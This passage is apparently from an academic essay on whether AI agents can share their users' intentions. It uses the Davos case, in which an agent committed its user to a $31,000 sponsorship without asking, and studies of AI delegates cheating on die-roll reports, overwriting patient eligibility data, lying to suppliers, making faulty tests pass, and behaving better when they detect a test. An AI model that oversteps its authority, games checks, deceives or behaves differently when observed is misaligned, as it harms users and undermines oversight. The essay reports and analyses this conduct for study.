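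AI agents often write out their plans, but those plans may not guide what they do. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but one part of the model had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. To test whether a written plan guides an agent, researchers would need to alter the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

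### An intention as a reason for choosing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without requiring a plan. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

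The formal definition uses a diagram of the variables in a situation and how they depend on one another. Some variables are the agent's decisions, and others are utilities, which measure how well things go for the agent. A setting is one way that all the outside chance factors could turn out, and a policy is a rule for deciding. Suppose an agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O, in a given setting, if there is some set Y containing O, some collection of settings W and some alternative policy π′ for which:

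expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y held, in W, at its values under π

W can differ from one variable to another, but for the variables in O it must include the setting in question. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning the inequality would fail if we removed anything from either.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and nothing depends on chance. Burning the garage then gives him 6 more than leaving it alone.

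| Held as if Bob had burned the garage | Utility of leaving it alone | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Insurance paid | 10 | Yes |
| Car destroyed | 0 | No |
| Both | 10 | Yes, but not minimal |

Bob therefore intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car. The inequality holds with both the insurance and the car, but the insurance alone is enough to satisfy it.

An observer usually can't see an agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy after such an intervention and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. They also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow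 fruit. It stopped hinting when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user suggested an apple. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the naming may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

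The definition works fairly well for human delegates. Peter would stay at home if the food for Joan's dinner were certain to arrive without him, so he intends her to have it. The soldier who guards the door for pay would keep guarding it even if the river crossing were certain to succeed, so he doesn't intend the crossing.

But Ward and colleagues' concept of intention differs from Bratman's. They deal with a single decision and set aside intentions for the future, which are Bratman's main subject. They explain intention by an agent's beliefs, utilities and choices, with no further state of having settled what to do. By their definition, Russell's paperclip machine intends to make ninety paperclips, though it keeps no plan from one moment to the next. A robot that fetches coffee intends every step its plan needs, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. But the definition only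 classifies steps the robot has chosen, whereas on Bratman's planning theory an intention also puts pressure on an agent to find steps it hasn't thought of yet.

The two views also disagree about Bratman's player, who tries to hit two targets knowing that only one hit is possible. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the player seems to intend to hit the first target in the settings where the first shot succeeds, and the second target in the settings where the second shot does. The two intentions then don't conflict, so there is no reason to deny, as Bratman does, that the player has both.

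If a user and an AI agent both intend the same outcome in Ward and colleagues' sense, they share an intention only in the way that Joan and the stranger across town do when both plan the same dinner. To show that they share an intention in a stronger sense, we would also need to know how the agent's intention depends on the user's.

### Delegated agency and accountability

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that what people call machine intention is really "delegated human agency". People set an AI agent's objectives, limits and stopping conditions, and the system carries out operations within them. If it reaches the objective by a route nobody expected, Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution, not autonomy. The argument relies on Robert Brandom's view that making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you to account. Only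 people judge whether a language model's output is correct, and only people answer for what follows. Fenoglio thinks this would be true however capable the model was, so no discovery about planned rhymes could change it. On this view, the machine does not share the intention of the person who delegates to it, because it has no intentions.

This argument is less effective against Bratman than against Roth. On Bratman's planning theory, a castaway who decides to start building a raft tomorrow has an intention, though nobody can hold them to it. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned to make commitments among other people, but would still have to show that every planning state depends on a shared practice of making commitments. But Roth thinks that parties who act together owe each other something. If an AI agent can't owe its user anything, it can fail at the task but can't let the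 user down as Tom would let Ruth down by forgetting her parcel. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing to make commitments.

Gervais and Nay think the law can avoid the question of what machines really intend. Courts have long treated intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a farm owner said he had signed an agreement to sell his farm as a joke, but the court enforced it because his conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on how autonomous, persistent and opaque the system is, whether its design induces people to rely on it, and where its owners deploy it. Responsibility would stay with the people or firms behind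 the system.

In a second experiment, AI agents negotiated a hundred simulated software licences. The agents invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions, and every negotiation ended in agreement. In the law of agency, misrepresentations within an agent's authority generally bind the principal. A firm could therefore be legally responsible for a bluff that nobody there had thought of, whether or not the software intended it in any psychological sense. As with the lawyer in Ludwig's example, the act would count as the principal's own. So a court's finding that a system acted intentionally would not be evidence that the system and its owner shared an intention.

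### Degrees of agency and minimal joint action

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reject a sharp line between agents and mechanisms. They list seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting independently. A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of these to a small degree. Today's AI agents have more, though people still set most of their final goals and the agents work out the sub-goals. Chai and Railton want such systems to become "genuine collaborators on joint tasks", able to take a critical view of what their users ask.

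On this view, an agent could also share an intention to a greater or lesser degree. A coding agent might hold its user's immediate end and form sub-plans that mesh with the user's without understanding why the user wants the program. But an agent with more agency doesn't necessarily share more of the intention, since the indifferent soldier has all seven capacities and still doesn't intend the crossing. Chai and Railton list joint planning separately, among the capacities of more sophisticated agents.

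Chai and Railton also disagree with Fenoglio about accountability. The law already holds corporations to account without assuming they have a single mind or moral feelings. Chai and Railton suggest that AI agents could be held accountable in a similar way, since restricting a system's resources or freedom would set back its goals, and it could learn from this. Gervais and Nay doubt that anyone can meaningfully punish such a system. If Chai and Railton are right, an AI agent might one day be able to owe its user something in the way Roth requires, though a penalty that changes a system's behaviour doesn't by itself show that the system owed anything.

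In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) argue that some interactions with machines fall between using a tool and acting together as people do. They reject Davidson's view that acting intentionally requires a web of connected beliefs, partly because small children seem to act jointly without one. They also reject Searle's view that only living things can have intentions. But they accept Bratman's point that people who truly collaborate must both intend the goal. Someone who helps make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint isn't collaborating in this sense.

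They doubt that any existing machine can intend an end, so they propose a minimal, lopsided kind of joint action. The person supplies the end, which the machine can't evaluate or reconsider, though it can be an expert on the means. Within the task, we should treat the machine as fully rational about means and as making no judgments about ends. The two can then act together without sharing an intention, much as Butterfill and Asarnow allow for small children.

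However, a machine might intend an end without having chosen it. Peter didn't choose to have a dinner on Saturday, and Roth's driver didn't choose to turn left, but each can adopt another person's decision and intend to carry it out. The inability to reconsider matters more, because Roth requires a delegate to be able to drop an intention when the reasons for it fail. GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions once the user had named the explosive, which suggests that a language model can at least reject a user's end. Strasser and Wilby could reply that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be harmless, so this standard also came from outside. But people learn many of their standards from others too, and we don't conclude that they can't judge what they're asked to do.

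## An AI agent asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speech at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland, and went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report from that March, describes what the agent did overnight. It searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or at least coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. It succeeded after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying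 nearly 4,000 euros just to attend.

### The slot and the sponsorship

Heyneman wanted to speak at Davos or, failing that, to meet people there. He had authorised some means to this end, such as finding contacts, writing to them and negotiating. The agent chose to buy a sponsorship, which got him the offer of a slot. But he presumably wanted to speak for the good of his company, and a $31,000 debt would do little to help the company.

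It is less clear how the sponsorship related to his instructions. According to the Times report, the agent went against them, which suggests that he had ruled out paying. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the agent as going beyond them, which it could have done even if he never mentioned money. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Andrew Lee, whose company makes the agent, says such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. None of these accounts quotes Heyneman's message, so the agent may have broken a limit he set, filled a gap in his instructions badly, or had to choose between instructions that conflicted.

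### Bratman's conditions at bedtime and at dawn

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent has intentions. Suppose that spending a night sending messages in pursuit of a goal is enough to count as having an intention.

On Bratman's account, Heyneman and the agent share an intention only if each intends that they get him a slot. Heyneman intended this. The agent pursued a slot, but it may have intended only to get somebody to say yes. If the businessman had said yes and then stopped replying, an agent that intended Heyneman to speak would have looked for another route, while one that intended only to get a yes would have reported success.

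Their intentions must also interlock. Heyneman meets his half of this condition, since he planned to get the slot through the agent's efforts. The agent's plan also worked through Heyneman, since it relied on him to pay, but he had no intention of paying.

The agent's sub-plan didn't mesh with Heyneman's, because it needed 24,000 francs that he didn't have. This clash alone doesn't rule out a shared intention, since Bratman requires only that each party intend the sub-plans to mesh. But an agent with that intention could have left Heyneman a message and waited until morning, and this one committed him instead. Ludwig's margin for error would have to be very wide to cover what the agent did. Heyneman also couldn't respond to any of the agent's actions, because he was asleep.

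The dependence was one-way, as it is in most errands. The agent would presumably have stopped if Heyneman had called it off, but if the agent had broken down, he could have kept his intention and written to the organisers himself. The last condition, openness, is easier to meet. His request made the goal clear to both of them. He didn't learn of the sponsorship until he woke, but Bratman doesn't require people to know each other's sub-plans in advance, just as Joan didn't need to know which shop Peter would use.

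When Heyneman went to bed, he and the agent may have come fairly close to sharing an intention to get a speaking slot, but they never shared an intention to buy one.

### Nobody told it to sponsor anything

Roth and Story look for an intention that the principal formed and the delegate took up. Heyneman intended the agent to get him a slot, and he could have passed that intention on in his message. He never intended to sponsor the event, so the decision to sponsor it had to come from the agent.

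A delegate isn't always at fault for making her own decision. Captain Reyes has to choose a ridge that Colonel Hart never considered, and she can still be acting on his decision to protect the unit. But Hart left that choice to her, and Heyneman may not have left it to the agent to decide whether to pay. If he had ruled out paying, the agent reopened a question he had settled rather than acting directly on his intention. If he said nothing about money, he would still have been disposed to refuse such a bill, and Bratman allows intentions to have tacit content of this kind. If he gave conflicting instructions, such as to get a slot at any price and to spend nothing, he had no consistent plan to hand over, and a sensible human assistant would have gone back and asked.

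Story's view of responsibility gives the reasonable result that Heyneman, unlike the chief executive who ordered a false announcement, isn't responsible for the sponsorship as his own act. One could still blame him for leaving the agent unsupervised.

Lusson's account of vicarious action gives a different answer. "So that Heyneman could speak at Davos" is a good explanation of why the agent agreed to the sponsorship, and would be even if Heyneman had forbidden the sponsorship. Lusson also requires Heyneman to have known that his demand was likely to succeed, which he could hardly have known, but that condition already looked too strict in the taxi case.

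The sponsorship could therefore serve Heyneman's purpose, as Lusson would say, even though he didn't intend it, as Story would say. The accounts disagree more sharply about whether Heyneman and the agent shared an intention to get the slot. Bratman's conditions don't all hold, partly because Heyneman's intention didn't depend on the agent's, so his account leaves the question open. Story doesn't require that dependence, so on his account they could have shared the intention. On Roth's account, the agent would also have to be able to understand and endorse Heyneman's reasons in order to act for them. On Lusson's, the agent could arrange the slot for Heyneman's sake without sharing any intention with him.

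### Yao's three types of interaction

To help courts decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, Yao sorts cases by how the person's plan relates to what the system does. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, as with a calculator. In collaborative planning, one side directs and the other carries out the plan. Usually the person directs, as Heyneman did, but sometimes the system does, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In autonomous drift, the system changes its goals or takes steps without checking with the user. Yao's main example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a chatbot companion that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves.

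Yao would have courts tell an unauthorised means from a new goal by searching the system's log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harm. The sponsorship was a way of getting to Davos, so Yao treats it as collaborative planning that went wrong. The closest legal comparison is a client who specifies a result and leaves the methods to an independent contractor. Such clients are generally not liable for those methods. Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable if the agent could agree to large payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

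Yao classifies individual steps because an incident can change type as it unfolds. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, so the agent began within the operator's plan and later departed from it. Similarly, a delegate could share its principal's intention for only part of a night's work.

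Yao uses Bratman's conditions to diagnose such failures but denies that people and current AI systems meet them. On Yao's view, the systems create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of long tasks, and users trust them as they would a competent partner.

Yao doesn't give enough support for this denial. Yao holds that current systems don't form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in common knowledge, and cites a 2004 article by Floridi and Sanders. But Bratman's account doesn't require a special we-intention or obligations, so a system that lacked both could still satisfy much of it if it had ordinary intentions with the right contents.

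The Davos incident doesn't show that the agent was only imitating, either. If a human assistant had bought the sponsorship, we would say that she had overstepped, not that she had only seemed to be working with Heyneman. If a system reliably had all the dispositions Bratman uses to explain tacit intentions, we would have good reason to think it was doing more than imitating. Heyneman's agent evidently lacked one of them, since it didn't check a large commitment with the person who would have to pay. Yao may be right about that agent, but the reason wouldn't apply to an agent that had them all.

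It is also unclear how many users are under the illusion. Yao relies on a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, published long before anyone could delegate a task to such an agent. Heyneman did go to sleep while the agent was running, but people also leave dishwashers running overnight without believing that the machines share their intentions.

Yao says that "interlocking subplans" failed in the Davos case, which conflates two of Bratman's conditions. The clearest failure was that the subplans didn't mesh. Yao proposes that the agent describe any high-risk step and wait for approval. This would help the subplans mesh, but it wouldn't give the agent any intention about Heyneman's intention. Yao also admits that users may get so used to such requests that they approve them without thinking.

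### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the largest AI developers have published how much of a user's plan they want their models to understand. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses in training its Claude models, distinguishes several things Claude should attend to. A user's immediate desires are what they are asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as keeping to the same programming language, which users might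 not mention even if asked to spell out their goals.

Heyneman's immediate desire was a speaking slot or some meetings, and his final goal was whatever he hoped to gain from them. Unless he had said that he didn't want to owe $31,000, that was a background standard. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

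If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather with customers, Anthropic wants it to respond like a new employee, who would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. Claude should generally give such instructions the benefit of the doubt even if it can't think of the reason. This comes close to Roth's idea of entitlement, though assuming that an employer has a good reason is not the same as acting for that reason.

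OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The company puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model helps someone compare job offers. It may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier, as long as it shows this assumption and lets them correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi adds that the model should check with people when they might not endorse their request on reflection.

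OpenAI also wants limits on what a model does on someone's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a business trip to London for which the model must first propose a $4,000 budget and a twenty-four-hour deadline, then stay within both even if exceeding them would benefit the user. The model may help people think through a choice, but it must not treat its prediction of what they want as their decision, a distinction Roth also makes.

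Both companies want their models to look past the literal request, but these examples suggest different safeguards. An agent following Anthropic's guidance should have realised that the founder of a tiny company might not want to spend $31,000, or asked him whether he did. An agent following OpenAI's London example would have proposed a budget before he went to bed. The agent could keep to that budget, which would protect him, even if it misunderstood what he wanted or didn't care about his purpose. As Shapiro suggested for hired workers, detailed instructions can make up for a lack of commitment.

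However, limits cover only what somebody has thought of. In another of the Model Spec's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, but the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should report the failure and ask whether the user will pay. A spending cap wouldn't rule out that lie, so the model has to understand that "by any means" doesn't include it.

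Models don't always behave as these documents prescribe. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a similar admission by Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic. It also describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and, to complete a task, uploaded malware to a real public software library, where the malware stayed for less than an hour.

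### An older rule for interpreting instructions

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long had a rule about what a delegate may assume a principal wants. Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American common law, a delegate has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct specify or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both kinds of authority depend on how the delegate reasonably understands the principal when acting. If the delegate knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. If not, the delegate must interpret the instructions as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty to the principal.

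If Heyneman had sent a human assistant the same message, which didn't mention money, the assistant would have had authority to contact organisers and perhaps to pay a small booking fee, but almost certainly not to agree to the sponsorship. Under the Restatement's commentary, a delegate with discretion should still doubt whether the principal meant to authorise acts that have serious legal consequences of their own. This resembles OpenAI's concern with limits, except that the delegate has to work out the limit from the circumstances.

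The legal rule doesn't require a shared intention. If Heyneman had written "spend whatever you need" to his assistant as a joke, and she had reasonably taken him seriously, she could have had authority to buy the sponsorship even though he never intended her to. On Story's account, he would have had no such intention to pass on. The law protects her reasonable reading because she can't see into his mind. The rule applies to Heyneman's AI agent only by analogy, since the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

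### What users complain about

Others have had experiences similar to Heyneman's. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 6,623 cases, across 4,367 posts, in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, eight of which concern what a delegate must understand or respect.

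| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Seemed to succeed but missed the user's aim | 1.9% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Exceeded its authority in using sub-agents | 0.6% |

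The sponsorship was a consequential step that the agent took without asking, and it may also have broken an explicit instruction. Users reported more than three times as many failures to ask as unnecessary questions. But these are shares of complaints rather than rates of failure, and people are less likely to post on Reddit about a needless question than about a deleted file. When the researchers checked the language model against human judgments, the failures it identified were usually real, but it missed about a third of all failures.

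Over the same period, the share of reported failures in a category that includes ignoring instructions and departing from the plan fell from 31 to 21 percent, while complaints about wasted resources and agents running endlessly rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people now give them longer tasks.

They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of failures and rated how serious and how noticeable each was. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the failures rated most serious tended to be those rated hardest to notice. On Bratman's account this is a problem of mutual responsiveness, because a principal can't adjust to a hidden sub-plan.

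Mittal and colleagues also cite work on "delegation regret" by Pochampally and others, which found that users often regretted delegating a task when the agent did more than they had authorised, even if they rated the result as successful. So a principal's plan can rule out some ways of reaching a goal, and a delegate that understands only the goal can achieve it and still leave the principal worse off.

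### Passing the goal to other agents

An AI agent can also hand parts of its task to sub-agents and become a principal itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that the first agent then has to pass on authority, responsibility and a clear statement of the work's purpose, as well as the work itself. The paper borrows the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions a subordinate carries out without critical thought. In current AI systems, according to the paper, this zone includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. If agent A instructs B, and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain because no agent questions it.

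Suppose Heyneman's agent had used one sub-agent to find contacts, another to negotiate and a third to handle the paperwork. It tells the negotiator to secure a slot without mentioning that Heyneman runs a tiny company. The businessman offers a slot to sponsors, the negotiator accepts, and the third sub-agent completes the forms. Each sub-agent has followed its instructions, but none had information about both the price and what Heyneman could afford.

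On Roth's view, an intention could survive such a chain, because a delegate can act on an intention without knowing whose it is. The negotiator could be carrying out Heyneman's decision to seek a slot even if it had never heard of him. Bratman's conditions would be much harder to meet, since the negotiator couldn't intend the slot by way of Heyneman's intention if it didn't know he existed. Its intentions could still interlock with those of the agent that instructed it, but that agent might have added decisions of its own. If that agent had told the negotiator to accept any terms, the negotiator would be acting on an intention that Heyneman never had.

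Anthropic considers a Claude model that directs sub-agents to be their principal, and says it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions. So if a negotiator reported that "we must pay by midnight", the first agent would assess the claim and could still refuse or wake Heyneman.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to challenge an instruction, or ask a person to verify it, when it breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context. They also recommend stricter controls on irreversible steps, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. The U.S. Army's older practice of teaching soldiers the intent of commanders two levels up would also help here. The negotiator would need Heyneman's reason for going to Davos and his spending limit, as well as the request from the agent above it.

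## People who tell a machine to maximise profit: goals that leave the intention unsaid

Heyneman did not want to sponsor the World Economic Forum, but other principals may welcome what a delegate does as long as they never have to ask for it. Someone who tells an accountant to "get the tax bill down" may want false figures, expect them without wanting them, or deliberately avoid thinking about the possibility.

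Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a similar opportunity with a machine. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would have earned 60.

### From writing rules to turning a dial

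The first study assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the die rolls without a machine. Another wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each number. A third trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let participants decline the machine and report the rolls themselves. Among those who used it, the results were almost the same.

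| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting the dial | about 15% |

Anyone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has decided to make a false report, and about a quarter of the rule-writers wrote rules like this. Far more people turned a dial that had the same effect. Köbis and colleagues think that the dial and the training data let people get a machine to cheat without telling it to, so they don't have to see themselves as dishonest.

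The dial's layout may explain part of the result. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so random choice would have made 14 percent of people honest, which is very close to the observed share. People weren't choosing at random, because between a third and a half of those who cheated chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. But anyone who chose the middle of the dial as a sensible compromise also counted as a partial cheat. This objection is weaker for the training data, where random choice would have made a third of people honest. Half were, which is still well below the share among the rule-writers.

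About half of the participants handed over the task, whether the machine had a dial, needed training data or needed rules. Köbis and colleagues had also expected fewer to do so with rules than with the other two. If people had been looking for a deniable way to cheat, the dial should have attracted more of them. Perhaps they had no such plan and gave in once the dial was in front of them, though each participant saw only one kind of machine and so couldn't compare.

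### Dishonest instructions in words

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human delegate and for a chatbot. Some asked bluntly for cheating, as in "please cheat for the maximum", while others hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who asked the delegate to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

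Another 975 people acted as the human delegates, and OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as the chatbot. When the principal wanted the maximum, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and the humans 42 percent. A further study used a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61 percent of fully dishonest requests in this game, and the humans with 26 percent. Both followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found similar results with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These three models still cheated most of the time when given a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting rolls worked much better, as long as it came at the end of the user's message.

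A delegate can comply without sharing the principal's intention. The researchers paid human delegates five cents for every report that matched what the principal expected, so a person who reported ten sixes may have wanted the payment and cared little about the principal's profit. GPT-4 was not paid, but it could have treated the instruction as a strong reason to cheat without adopting the principal's decision as its own.

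All four models date from before 2025, and newer ones have faced similar pressure in other tasks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, into 40 simulated jobs where the honest result fell short of a target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had orders to invite only those who met the medical criteria. The user required it to invite at least 50 eligible patients each day, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. Minimax-M2.7 decided that the other 25 patients' test results were probably data entry errors and overwrote them.

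In one version of each job the user insisted on the result, and in the other the user only made clear that it would be welcome. The twelve models committed serious violations in an average of about 33 percent of runs when the user insisted and 29 percent when the user didn't. Grok 4.20 had the highest overall rate, 63 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. Insisting made a larger difference for some models, but most of those that broke the rules did so often even when the user hadn't insisted, so it would be hard to say that they had merely adopted a decision the user had made.

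*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found a bigger effect of wording, with agents misbehaving in 70 percent of cases when their goal was explicit and 44 percent when it was only implied. Perhaps the unclear goal made them more cautious. If so, a vague goal may tempt the principal into wrongdoing while making the agent less likely to misbehave.

Results for the newest models also depend on whether a model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's hardly changed.

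### What the person at the dial intended

Suppose that Clare turns the dial to "maximize profit". The machine reports ten sixes, eight of them false, and she collects 60 cents.

If she knew how the machine worked, we would naturally say that she intended the false reports. The machine had no other way of raising her pay, so the false reports were her means to the extra 25 cents. Ward and colleagues' test gives a similar answer. If the ten sixes had been guaranteed whatever she did, she would have had no reason to prefer "maximize profit" to "maximize accuracy".

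The distinction between intending and foreseeing excuses Clare no more than it excuses a person who sees a one and types "6". Clare could say that she intended only the sixes and merely foresaw that eight would be false. She gets paid for the number reported, whether or not it is true, and would have been just as happy if the die had landed on six every time. Strictly, Ward and colleagues' test supports her, since the falsity itself earns her nothing. But the person who types "6" could say the same, and we would still call that person a liar.

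It is easier to find a principal who foresees an agent's conduct without intending it when the agent can make a profit honestly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It is told to maximise profits and that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than any of them.

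An owner who gave these instructions to an agent for the first time might not expect it to lie. After reading about Opus 5.5's emails, she would expect that model to lie. If she still chose it because it was good at keeping the machine stocked, she would foresee the lies without intending them, but if she chose it because lying gets lower prices, she would intend them. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people choosing a delegate saw how the candidates had reported die rolls in the past and preferred the dishonest ones, presumably because they wanted false reports.

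Clare may also have avoided forming a view. She could intend that the machine earn as much as possible and leave the method to it, much as Joan left the choice of shop to Peter. But Joan did so because any shop would do, whereas Clare would be doing it because she might not like the answer. The dial lets her do this because she can turn it without considering what the machine will report when the die shows a one, which she would have to decide if she were writing rules.

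The intermediate settings leave even more undecided. At these settings, Köbis and colleagues' machine picked a target total between 35 and 60 and raised rolls at random until they added up to it. A person who chose the middle of the dial could have intended some rolls to be misreported, but not the fourth roll in particular to be changed from a one to a five.

### Sharing an intention that nobody formed

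The machine with the dial only adjusts a list of numbers until they reach a total, so it can't share Clare's intention on any account that requires a delegate to have intentions. Suppose instead that she gives the same goal in words to a language model that can have intentions.

On Story's account, if Clare has decided on false reports and writes "report a six every time", the model can adopt that decision. If she has avoided the question and writes "make as much as you can", the model can adopt her intention to make money, but any decision to lie is its own, because she has no intention to lie that it could share. The lies may still serve her purpose, and she may deserve blame for not asking how the money would be made.

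A hint is harder to classify. The participant who would "not be too sad" to earn more may have been giving a polite order, confident that the delegate would understand. That could pass on an intention as well as a blunt order does, while making the intention easier to deny to other people. But the participant may have wanted the delegate to choose, so as not to be the one who chose to cheat. In that case the hint works only if the delegate deliberates, because the participant hinted to avoid making a decision and so has none for the delegate to take up.

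Bratman's openness condition can fail even when the principal has made up her mind. If Clare privately hopes for sixes and words her message so that nobody could tell, she and the model may both intend false reports, but this isn't out in the open between them. A hint that they both understand would satisfy the condition, even if an outsider couldn't prove what it meant. They could also openly share the broader intention to make money while she didn't know about the lies, just as Heyneman didn't know about the sponsorship until he woke.

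Openness also depends on the delegate. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents told to make a set of tests pass when one test contradicted the specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 trials by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, and never explained the conflict. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 trials, but in 70 of those it explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test. A principal who receives such an explanation can accept or reject the shortcut, but she can no longer avoid having a view, which someone in Clare's position might not welcome.

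### An experiment to tell the readings apart

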